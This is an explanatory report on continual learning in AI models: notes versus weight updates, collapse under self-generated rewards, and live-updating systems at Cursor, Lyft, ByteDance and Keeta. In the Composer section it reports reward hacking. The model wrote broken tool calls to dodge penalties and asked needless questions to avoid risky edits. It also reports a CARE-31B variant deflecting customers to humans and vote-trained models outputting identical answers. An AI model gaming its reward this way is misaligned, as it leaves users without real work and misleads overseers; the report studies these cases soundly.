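*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) gives stronger support for using both notes and weight updates. Its method improves the model's context while training its weights, so the context can hold task-specific lessons. On reasoning problems, this needed as little as a third of the training samples that reinforcement learning alone did. The model also stayed closer to its starting behaviour and learned the next task more easily. This suggests that notes could make weight updates safer by reducing what the weights need to learn.

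The best evidence that weights can learn something notes don't comes from puzzles. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, gave systems a stream of 200 coloured-grid puzzles based on 25 hidden rules. The rules kept returning with new grids, so a remembered answer was useless. A system paid for each wrong answer and each worked example it requested. After the stream, Lenton and colleagues froze it and measured how much less it spent than a version that had kept nothing, both on the familiar rules and on 100 unseen puzzles. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

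| What the system kept | Weights changed? | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on unseen puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that the model wrote in its harness | No | −1% | −1% |
| Every worked example it had paid for | No | 37% | −1% |
| A checked program for each rule | No | 65% | 3% |
| Training to imitate a stronger model | Yes | 57% | 29% |

Stored programs did at least as well as training when the rules were familiar, but only training clearly helped with new rules. Patel and Byrnes would expect this, since getting better at unfamiliar puzzles depends more on skill than on knowing facts.

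However, the model was trained to copy GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model that had also received expert guidance. Lenton and colleagues tried reinforcement learning and self-distillation without that teacher, and neither worked, so the experiment didn't show a model acquiring the skill by itself. Part of the gain also came from learning to operate the harness. The untrained model solved 18 of the unseen puzzles inside the harness, but 31 without it. The trained model solved 47 to 52, so it had learned something about the puzzles too.

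### How notes go wrong

Freezing the weights protects what the network knows, but the system as a whole can still forget. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, demonstrated this with Gemini 3.6 Flash, whose weights never changed. They tested three ways of learning from experience:

- **ReasoningBank** stores a lesson from each task and retrieves the one whose original request most resembles the new one.
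- **GEPA** rewrites a section of the prompt that the agent reads every time.
- **Meta-Harness** edits the prompt, the notes and even the harness's code.

The agents worked through four streams of tasks in blocks of 50, without being told when a new block began. One stream changed the subject by moving between databases, one changed the correct way of working, one changed the whole environment, and one combined these shifts. On average across the streams, agents finished 2.5 points above their starting accuracy with ReasoningBank, 3.7 with GEPA and 1.4 with Meta-Harness. In every stream, the method that learned most during its own blocks was less stable than the most cautious one.

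The worst conflicts came when similar requests needed opposite responses. In one block, users left out necessary details and the agent had to ask for them. In the next, users supplied everything and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. GEPA raised accuracy on the first kind of request by 15.5 points, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained after the second block. The agent asked for missing details in 29.8% of attempts after the first block and 11.2% after the second. The later instructions had overwritten the earlier ones, as a gradient step can overwrite an old skill.

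Keeping separate notes didn't solve this. ReasoningBank lost 8 of the 12.5 points it had gained on the first kind of request, although it hadn't deleted any of the relevant lessons. By the end, it retrieved a lesson from the other kind for 52% of those requests, because the two kinds were worded almost identically. No similarity threshold could have separated them. The coding assistant would have the same problem if one project required approval before a database change and a neighbouring project didn't.

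Rewriting also weakens the argument that notes are easy to undo. When the combined stream moved from databases to another kind of task, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice, totaling 3,386 characters, into one section of 1,034. By the end, the gain on one of the databases had disappeared. To recover a lost lesson, an engineer has to restore an older copy of the file, because deleting a line won't bring the lesson back. Restoring the older copy may lose newer lessons, which is the same trade-off as going back to an earlier checkpoint.

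Meta-Harness had an automatic check that accepted an edit only if it improved results on test problems from the current block. In the streams that changed only the subject or only the way of working, the check rejected at least half the edits, so the agent forgot little but also learned little. When Chen and colleagues removed the check, stability got worse in both.

Notes can also mislead even when nothing has overwritten them. After the database migration in Asawa and colleagues' tests, agents often kept early, mistaken beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. When Mirtaheri and colleagues moved transcripts between environments, the transcripts improved success on the code tasks but reduced it on the apps. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, some models also bring up notes unrelated to the request, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 still does this.

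An assistant with notes therefore needs most of the upkeep that a retrained one does. It has no learning rate to tune, but somebody has to decide which corrections to record, how many notes to load and when a note is out of date. They also have to test the assistant after its notes change, since a line of text can alter its behaviour as surely as new weights can.

A harness may store the right lesson and still fail to show it to the model when it is needed. In *Continual-ARC*, GLM-5.3 Flash wrote down a rule for every puzzle type it met, but its harness showed it only six stored entries at a time, selected before the next puzzle was known. The model saw the relevant rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when a puzzle type returned. Lenton and colleagues found this by inspecting what the harness had stored and shown. When they told the model to save a tested program for each rule and reuse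 it, its saving on familiar rules rose from about 25% to 74%. Without someone to inspect the files, the model would have kept paying for examples of rules it had already written down.

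## What happens when a model trains for a long time without human labels?

A label is the right answer attached to a training example, such as the word "cat" for a photograph of a cat. When nobody supplies labels, feedback has to come from the model's own outputs or from something outside the model, such as a program that runs code the model has written. Training on the model's own outputs often works well at first, but in long experiments it has usually made the model worse.

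### Training a model to be more confident

The simplest self-generated signal is confidence. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is:

H = − Σ p · log p

where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the probability of each. An image model that gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one that gives them 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Entropy minimisation takes gradient steps that lower this number, which makes the model's leading guess more probable. That helps if the leading guess is usually right, as it might be for photographs taken in light fog. But the formula doesn't depend on what the photograph shows. A model that answered "cat" with complete certainty every time would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score.

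*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested how long such methods keep working. It used streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual test. Each image had two kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, and over each stream one kind slowly strengthened while the other faded. The table shows the average accuracy (%) of ResNet-50, a standard image network, at sorting the images into 1,000 categories.

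| Method | Older, shorter stream | Long stream, easy | Long stream, medium | Long stream, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, left alone | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent: plain entropy minimisation | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA: restores 0.1% of the weights at every step | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA: skips uncertain and repetitive predictions | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA: ETA plus a penalty for moving the weights | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
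| RDumb: ETA with regular resets | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Press and colleagues count a method as collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the original, unadapted model. ETA more than doubled the original model's accuracy on the shorter stream but collapsed on the long streams of medium and hard difficulty. EATA did not collapse with this network, but it did with a vision transformer, a newer design, scoring 38.5% on the medium-difficulty streams compared with the original model's 42.0%. Both methods trained only the scale and shift settings in the network's normalisation layers, so restricting training to a small set of weights is not enough to prevent collapse.

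RDumb restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. It did best in every column because this kind of adaptation is quick. ETA's accuracy on separate test images peaked after about 12,500 images and then slowly declined, so a reset loses little. With one transformer, however, RDumb scored slightly below the original model on the hard streams.

Resetting prevents collapse, but the model can no longer learn over the long term. A coding assistant reset to its original weights every week would go back to suggesting `log_event` each time. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) adds that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that no single reset interval is likely to suit every case. Its method performs about as well as RDumb and has no interval to tune.

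Ideally, an automatic system would reset only when collapse was approaching. Weight growth is the obvious warning sign, but Press and colleagues found that during entropy minimisation the weights grew very large only after accuracy had collapsed.

### Rewarding the majority answer

For language models, the most studied self-generated signal is a vote among the model's own answers. In test-time reinforcement learning (*TTRL*; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes 64 answers to a question. A program extracts the final answers and treats the most common one as correct. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. Training on 32 of the answers makes the most common answer more probable, and the updated model then generates the answers for the next vote.

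The early gains are large. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, without seeing any of the solutions. However, its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

The danger is that a wrong answer can win the vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out the most that one round of training can do to the winner's odds (its probability divided by the probability of everything else):

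new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its previous version. Suppose β makes the odds double each round. The coding assistant has only partly learned the change from `log_event` to `audit_write`, so it still uses the old function half the time. It also occasionally invents a function.

| Round | `log_event` (wrong) | `audit_write` (right) | Invented function (wrong) |
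|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 26.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 4.7% | 1.2% |

A real gradient step makes only part of this change, so the full change would take more rounds. The average reward equals the share of answers that match the winner, so it rises from 0.50 to 0.94 while the assistant gets worse. If `audit_write` had started with 50%, it would have risen to 94% by the same arithmetic.

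### Why wrong votes can still help

This example treats one question in isolation, so it is hard to see from it how Zuo and colleagues' model improved so much. The model's majority answer was initially right on only 37% of the AIME problems.

Part of the explanation is that the wrong answers were scattered. Suppose the right answer is 7, and ten attempts produce 12 three times, 7 once and six other numbers once each. The vote wrongly picks 12, but the six other wrong answers still correctly get zero reward. Zuo and colleagues found that 92% of the individual rewards were correct at the start of training. In the `log_event` example, the errors are concentrated on one answer, so only the invented function gets the right reward.

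The other part is that questions share weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured the gradients and found that, at ordinary batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers. The rest comes from the other questions in the batch. If their errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and the useful part of the update remains.

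To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted some of the rewards in a correct set. Flipping 30% of the rewards at random left the direction of the average update unchanged. Flipping 20% by a shared rule, which punished the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, produced an update whose cosine with the correct one was only 0.29 (1 means the same direction). When the rule flipped about 31%, the update pointed slightly the wrong way.

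They also trained a 4-billion-weight model on majority votes for 20 steps and tested it on hard problems it hadn't trained on. Its majority answer had been wrong on 66 of these problems before training, and was right on 13 of those afterward. On a set of 500 problems, training on votes raised majority accuracy from 74.7% to 77.2%, but training on true answers raised it to 84.5%.

This is good evidence that majority voting can do more than reinforce a model's existing answers, at least for a while, but it is less encouraging for a deployed assistant. Unlike a scattered error, an outdated function name recurs in every request that involves logging, so those requests would all push the weights in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues make the same point about widely shared misconceptions. Even in their mathematics runs, the errors accumulated slightly faster from step to step than unrelated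 errors would.

### What happens in longer runs

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on about 17,400 mathematics problems, rewarding it when its answer matched the majority of its own answers to the same problem. For the first few hundred steps, it improved about as fast as a model trained on the true answers. Its performance peaked between steps 400 and 600 and then deteriorated. By the end, it produced near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Identical answers earn the full reward because they always match the majority. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on majority votes gave "0" as its final answer even after reasoning correctly.

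The most thorough comparison, by He et al., tested five self-generated rewards and varied the main settings of each. Performance eventually declined under nearly every combination, in ways that depended on the reward. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers the total. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest to decline, but even with the most stable settings combined, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, which an assistant taking one step an hour would reach in about six weeks.

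The outcome also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that prolonged training on votes damaged every model tested except one that specialised in mathematics. When the reward was confidence, prolonged training damaged all of them, and the mathematics model collapsed after about 200 steps.

More data made things worse. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. It stayed stable with 128 or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on a simple model in which every problem has two possible answers. The score z_i decides which answer problem i favours, and part of it depends on a weight that all N problems share. On average, the score changes at the rate

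(η/N) · F(z_i) + η · λ² · (average of F over all problems)

F is the push on each problem towards its current majority answer, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the shared weight. The first term makes each problem settle on its own answer. The second moves all problems in the same direction, for instance towards the answer "0".

If half the problems favour each answer, their pushes cancel and the second term is zero. But random sampling always leaves a slight imbalance, which grows for as long as most of the problems have not settled. With more problems, each gets a smaller share of the training and takes longer to settle, while the shared push stays as strong. Above some critical number of problems, the imbalance dominates and they all end up with the same answer. Doubling λ cuts that number to roughly a quarter.

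Ding's simulations matched these predictions. In a small network similar to a language model, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But the theory was no better at forecasting which of the network's runs would fail than assuming that all of them would.

Deployment looks more like the unstable case, since an assistant keeps receiving new problems. Training on a small set of problems may be stable only because learning soon stops, in which case it isn't continual learning. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model's answers to each problem quickly come to agree with each other, after which every answer earns the same reward and the weights stop changing.

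### Preventing the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** They kept 1% of the problems with true answers and stopped when accuracy on those peaked. This preserved most of the gain, but it requires labels, and it ends the learning.
- **Voting once.** They took all the votes from the original model and never updated them. Training became much more stable and did about as well. However, votes from a model that prefers `log_event` will always favour `log_event`.
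- **Using easier problems.** They trained on the third of the problems where the model agreed with itself most. The model kept improving over three passes through the data, but this filter removes the unfamiliar work that a deployed system most needs to learn from.

Other remedies make the vote more reliable. *Co-rewarding* rewards an answer for matching the majority answer to a rephrased version of the question, which makes training steadier. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant each winning answer is and how often the winner changes, then intervenes when a problem looks risky. These methods don't need labels, but they can't fully separate agreement from correctness. In the `log_event` example, the wrong answer has 94% of the vote and the winner never changes, so its record looks the same as a right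 answer's.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the limit more generally. Some voting errors come from drawing too few answers, and a system can reduce those by trusting close votes less. Wang and colleagues' method does this and matched or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons. But if the model's most probable answer is wrong, drawing more answers only makes the wrong result more certain. They conclude that a system generally can't identify this kind of error without outside supervision.

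### Learning from self-written examples

A model can also write its own training material. In SEAL, the method introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), the model reads a passage and lists things that follow from it. It then trains an adapter on that list and answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

SEAL also trains the model to write better lists. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five, and a separate copy trained on each. Zweiger and colleagues kept the list that produced the best answers and trained the model to write more like it, then repeated the process once. These are the results for a 7-billion-weight model on new passages, taken one at a time:

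| Training material | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 |
| The passage and the model's lists, before SEAL | 39.7 |
| The passage and lists from GPT-4.1, a stronger model | 46.3 |
| The passage and the model's lists, after SEAL | 47.0 |

The passage comes from outside the model, so SEAL can add knowledge that voting can't. But when the model learned from eight passages in a row, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined, though it didn't collapse completely. SEAL had no mechanism to prevent this. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that estimates how much each update would make the model forget, then accepts, shrinks or rejects the update.

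SEAL also relies on human labels, because its reward depended on questions and reference answers supplied with each training passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. That would remove the need for supplied questions and answers, but a model that misread the passage could then write a false statement, learn it and mark its own answer correct.

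Repeatedly training on generated text carries another risk, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called model collapse in 2024. They trained each generation of a model on the output of the one before, and rare material disappeared first. Suppose 1% of programs use a certain function, and a model reproduces that rate perfectly. If the next model trains on 100 of its programs, there is a 37% chance that none of them uses the function. That model then has no example to learn from, and neither does any later one.

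Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that collapse depends on throwing away the real data. When they added generated data to the original data instead of replacing it, the models didn't collapse. In the example, if real programs always make up half the training set, the function's share can't fall below 0.5%.

This reply answers much of the original worry, but it helps a deployed assistant less. The old data protects rare knowledge, but it also contains `log_event`. The assistant also needs recent real code, and its own suggestions will make up a growing part of that code. It's unclear how much either result applies to voting. Shafayat and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning rewards a model's answers rather than training it to copy them, and that the collapse they observed came from the model exploiting the reward.

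### Rewards from outside the model

Some tasks are hard to do but easy to check. A program can run code against tests, check a formula by trying numbers in it, or verify every step of a formal proof. These checks stay the same when the model's predictions change. Suppose the assistant starts with the same probabilities as before, 50%, 40% and 10%, but is rewarded only if its code runs. The removed function and the invented one both fail, so only `audit_write` is rewarded. If its odds double each round, its probability rises from 40% to 57% after one round and 91% after four.

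*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines voting with tools that check the answers, so that a popular wrong answer can lose. He et al. argue that outside checks are the more promising route to long-term improvement. They point to systems that learn by solving programming tasks or proving mathematical statements, where the checker does not become less reliable as the model improves.

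Their own experiment gives only preliminary support for this. They trained small models to combine given numbers into an expression that reaches a target, and had each model check its own expressions. Accuracy kept rising and ended higher than with an entropy reward. But around step 200, the self-checks became less accurate as training began to exploit their mistakes, before recovering. One model learned successfully with one wording of the checking instructions and failed with another.

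Even a true outside check can reward the wrong result. Programmers often test code with a stand-in for the logging system to keep test entries out of the real log. If the stand-in still accepts `log_event`, code that calls the outdated function passes and the reward reinforces it. Somebody has to notice that the test is out of date. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it proves the intended statement.

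It is hard to estimate how much deployed work can be checked automatically. Coding is one of the best cases, but even so, a program can check only whether the code runs and passes its tests, not whether it is easy to maintain or does what the programmer intended. Most writing, advice and planning has no equivalent of a test suite. Voting doesn't work for these tasks either, because it needs short answers that a program can compare, and two good summaries of a meeting will rarely match. The main outside signal for such work is how users react.

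## Which deployed systems already update their weights, and what do people still do for them?

Several companies update their models' weights while customers use them, at intervals from a few seconds to a few weeks. All of these systems get feedback from outside the model, so they avoid the collapse that training a model on votes among its own answers tends to cause. But people designed every training signal, and none of these companies has published results from running its system without staff intervention.

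### A coding agent that learns from its users

Composer, Cursor's coding model, is the closest to the assistant in the running example. It edits files and runs terminal commands for a programmer, who may keep the changes, undo them or complain. Jackson and colleagues train it on real programmers' reactions because simulating a programmer is much harder than simulating the programmer's computer.

Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Software in the editor records how programmers responded, and Cursor's training system converts those responses into rewards. It then adjusts all of the model's weights and runs the new checkpoint through several test suites, including CursorBench, to check for significant regressions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours, so running it without a break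 would produce about 1,750 versions a year.

The short cycle keeps the training data on-policy, or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say that training on reactions to older checkpoints would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh reactions are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of them.

Cursor measured the benefit with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. For Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest. For example, if the 2.28% is a relative change and 70% of edits survived before, 71.6% would survive afterwards. Cursor didn't publish starting rates, margins of error or test lengths.

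### How Composer learned to avoid penalties

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, which the model writes to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an incorrectly formatted call, so Composer learned to write broken calls when it was likely to fail at the task.

A simplified example shows how this can happen even though broken calls never earned a reward. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success on a hard task. An honest attempt then earns −0.4 on average, so training makes such attempts less probable. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, the alternatives become more probable, including the broken call, which is never penalised. Cursor's staff fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data as negative examples.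 In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, so an honest attempt would be the better choice.

Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the programmer for clarification. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. This was harder to fix because Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward kept favouring more questions, however many the model already asked. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change while monitoring the model and modified the reward until the editing rate stabilised. They write that the rate would otherwise have dropped steeply.

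They argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and will object when it isn't, and that each exploit becomes a bug report that helps improve the training system. Users' objections do help with detection, but somebody still has to read the report and decide what to change. In this case, staff had to judge how much asking was too much, whereas an unattended Composer would have had only the faulty reward to guide it.

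Whatever automatic checks Cursor had at the time didn't stop either problem before it became a habit. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they found the broken calls, how long either habit lasted or how many released checkpoints had it.

### Learning when to make a suggestion

Cursor had already used live training on Tab, a smaller job in the same editor. Tab predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an example reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

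0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is 0.15 for showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance, so the model should show only the first. Showing nothing is better only when the chance is below 25%, whereas Composer's reward had no such limit on asking questions. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size, perhaps because the model could otherwise collect easy acceptances by suggesting closing brackets.

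Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step, and the model receives roughly 25 to 33 million requests in that time. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would make 79, and programmers would still accept about 30 but reject 49 instead of 70. Tab's gain came mostly from withholding bad suggestions, which makes the editor less distracting but is a much narrower achievement than learning to write better code.

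A small separate model can do part of this job. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain mention a 2022 finding by Parth Thakkar that GitHub Copilot scored its suggestions using 11 pieces of information, such as the programming language, and hid those scoring below 15%. They preferred to change Tab itself because it already had a detailed representation of the code. They don't describe a release test or any repairs to the reward, though Cursor may well have needed both.

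### Matching drivers and riders

Lyft's ride-hailing system updates much more often than Cursor's models and has much less to learn. It matches waiting riders with available drivers every few seconds. Choosing the nearest driver can be a mistake, because each trip also determines where that driver will be free next. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft began estimating the future earnings of a driver at each place and time, and updating the estimates from live trips.

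After a trip from situation s to situation s′, the basic update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γ^d · V(s′) − V(s)]

V is the estimated value of being in a situation, r is the fare, α is the learning rate, d is the length of the trip, and γ discounts later earnings. Suppose a driver in Oakland at 7 a.m. can expect to earn $225 and takes a $45 ride to a part of San Francisco where the estimate is $200. Ignoring the discount, the trip is worth $45 + $200 = $245, or $20 more than expected. With a learning rate of 0.1, the Oakland estimate rises by $2, to $227. When a driver sits idle, the estimate falls.

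The estimates can adjust to events that nobody has labelled. In Miami, they rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when demand increased and drivers were scarce, and returned to about that level at the end of the week. Lyft wants new estimates to replace old ones, so forgetting is much less of a problem than it is for a language model.

Lyft's system calculates each estimate as a weighted sum of values for factors such as location, time and vehicle type, rather than using a deep neural network. Azagirre and colleagues considered deep learning but decided it wasn't transparent enough for such a critical part of the business. So although Lyft's success is good evidence for live learning, it only weakly supports the idea that a large network could keep learning safely.

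To test the system, Lyft switched it on and off for a month in all its regions. An ordinary A/B test would have been misleading because both groups would have shared the same pool of drivers. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so the test needed blocks of more than four hours. With the new system on, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3% and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year and introduced the system everywhere in 2021.

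That figure measures the combined benefit of estimating drivers' future earnings and updating those estimates live, because the method Lyft used during the control periods did neither. To isolate the value of continual learning, Lyft would have needed to test a third system that used estimates from, say, the previous week.

The project ran from early 2020 to late 2021. Engineers built simulators, tuned settings and coordinated with other teams whose systems the new algorithm might affect. An early version didn't account for some complexities of the marketplace and recommended poor matches in a "nontrivial number of cases". Azagirre and colleagues warn that such complexities may require regular changes to the algorithm as Lyft's service evolves. They don't say how many changes it needed after launch.

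### Recommendations that update every minute

Recommendation systems have a similar advantage, because users constantly reveal whether a prediction was right. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The system predicts actions such as clicks and likes, then trains on what users actually do.

Monolith's models have two kinds of weights. Embedding tables hold a separate list of numbers for each user, video or other item, while a shared neural network combines those lists into a prediction. A click changes only the few lists involved, so Monolith can send the changed ones to the live system about once a minute. If 100,000 lists of 1,024 numbers change in a minute, the system sends about 400 megabytes, whereas a whole model usually takes up several terabytes. The shared network changes more slowly, and Monolith updates its live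 copy once a day, when traffic is low.

Liu and colleagues used a week of public advertising data to test whether more frequent updates improve a model's predictions. They trained a model on the first five days, then went through the other two in order, with the model predicting each portion before training on it. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked advert above a randomly chosen unclicked one. AUC was 0.24 percentage points higher with updates every five hours than with no updates after the fifth day. The gain was 0.34 points with hourly updates and rose only slightly, to 0.37 points, with updates every 30 minutes.

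A live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models showed much larger gains. Over seven days, online training improved AUC by between 14% and 18% compared with batch training. Liu and colleagues don't give the underlying scores or explain why the gains were so much larger than on the public data. Still, among the live systems here, this test is the most direct evidence that continual updates help, because it compared two ways of training a model for the same job.

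Monolith also filters out users and items that appear too rarely, and deletes the lists it stores for those that have been inactive for a set period. Engineers choose the thresholds. They also retrain the model on historical data when they change its architecture.

Monolith saves a copy of its weights every day in case a machine fails. With 1,000 machines and a 0.01% daily chance of failure for each, one fails about every ten days. If 15 million people use the service each day, a failure loses one day of feedback from about 15,000 of them. Liu and colleagues found that this loss had almost no effect on quality. But if a software fault filled the data with false clicks, Monolith could start learning from them within minutes. The paper describes no release test that would stop such an update and no rule for undoing it.

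### A language model in customer service

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the human work. It describes a customer-service model at Keeta, a food-delivery company owned by the Chinese company Meituan. The model, CARE-31B, started as Gemma-4-31B-IT, a general-purpose language model with 31 billion weights. Its developers first trained it on past conversations, then released five further versions, each trained on mistakes that earlier ones had made with real customers.

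A more capable outside model inspects CARE-31B's conversations around the clock. When it confirms a failure, it identifies the cause. The cause may be a broken tool or a badly written company procedure, in which case training CARE-31B on the failure would teach it to work around someone else's error. If CARE-31B caused the failure, the outside model finds the first wrong decision and writes a small correction. CARE-31B then trains by self-distillation, much as in SDFT, with the diagnosis and correction in place of a demonstration. The last round used only 280 corrections and 210 training steps.

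Each new version goes through 559 simulated conversations, and the outside model checks the transcripts for further mistakes. These are the results, with customer satisfaction measured against GPT-5.4, the model that Keeta was replacing and that served other customers at the same time:

| Version | In service | Simulated cases passed (%) | Conversations with a confirmed failure (%) | Satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 (points) |
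|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 July–11 August | 93.0 | 6.42 | −4.57 |
| 1 | 11–18 August | 93.1 | 4.35 | −8.02 |
| 2 | 18–27 August | 94.6 | 4.72 | −4.87 |
| 3 | 27 August–4 September | 95.3 | 4.47 | −3.13 |
| 4 | 10–24 September | 95.2 | 4.11 | +0.34 |
| 5 | 5–15 October | 94.1 | 1.97 | +1.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | Throughout | 96.8 | 4.60 | – |

Confirmed failures fell substantially. The satisfaction figures are noisier because few customers leave ratings, and the last two differences are too small to distinguish from zero. The results suggest that CARE-31B caught up with GPT-5.4, but not that it overtook it. Engineers were also changing the software around both models during these weeks, so although comparisons within a period still hold, the trend from version to version isn't due to training alone.

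Jiang and colleagues saw a failure similar to Composer's habit of asking questions when they tried training version 4 with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer the corrected response over the faulty one. The model began handing customers to a human agent in its first turn. Its confirmed failure rate was only 1.88%, but it passed just 15.1% of the simulated cases, which also tested whether it had solved the customer's problem. A test that counted only mistakes would have ranked this model slightly above the version that Keeta released.

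People still repair the tools and procedures, review some of the cases that the outside model can't settle, and approve every release. Business staff also revise the company's procedures whenever they choose. Jiang and colleagues call the system "self-improving in its weights and training experience, not autonomous". They kept the diagnosis outside CARE-31B because a model that judged its own failures could reinforce its errors.

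Replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the cost of serving each order by 70.5%. That calculation leaves out research and the additional operations staff, so it doesn't show how much of the saving would go to upkeep.

### Why narrow systems come closest to running alone

The table compares the five live systems. "None described" means only that the published account doesn't mention any.

| System | Time between updates | Training signal | Task | Test before an update goes live | Work by people |
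|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | As little as 5 hours | Programmers' reactions | Multi-step coding | Several test suites | Monitored behaviour; changed the reward after two exploits |
| Cursor Tab | 1.5–2 hours | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Suggesting the next edit | None described | Designed the reward; no repairs described |
| Lyft | A few seconds | Fares, trips and driver positions | Estimating a driver's future earnings | None described for each update; month-long trial before launch | Tuned settings; dealt with poor matches in an early version |
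| Monolith | About a minute for embeddings; a day for the shared network | Clicks, likes and other actions | Ranking items and adverts | None described | Set the filters; retrained after changes to the architecture |
| CARE-31B | 1–4 weeks | Corrections to confirmed failures | Food-delivery customer service | Simulation and inspection, then a live comparison | Repaired tools and procedures; reviewed unclear cases; approved each release |

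Lyft's system and Monolith come closest to running without people between updates. Nobody could approve a change every minute, let alone every few seconds. The systems can run without such approval partly because their predictions can soon be checked against what happens. If Lyft's estimate for the city centre is too high, drivers who go there earn less than predicted, and later updates lower the estimate.

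Composer's training doesn't correct itself in this way. If exploiting a loophole scores well, further training reinforces that behavior. Tab uses the same general kind of training, but it can only show an edit or show nothing, and it usually gets feedback within moments on whether the programmer wanted the edit.

A narrow system also has fewer abilities to lose. Monolith doesn't need to retain information about a video that nobody watches any more, and Tab doesn't have to refuse dangerous requests or explain a legal contract. Mistakes by narrow systems tend to do less harm, too. A bad match may delay a rider by ten minutes, while a coding agent that can run terminal commands might delete a database.

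Fast feedback matters because a system can't correct an error until it has evidence of one. Composer's users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before reporting back. Feedback would then be less frequent, but also clearer, because the programmer would be judging a finished job.

Behdin and colleagues use Tab and Lyft as case studies in their argument for learning after release. The cases support the argument for narrow tasks with plentiful feedback, but they don't show that a reward stays trustworthy without human help. Even if ByteDance could predict clicks perfectly, people would still have to decide whether more clicks are good for its users.

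### What the published accounts leave out

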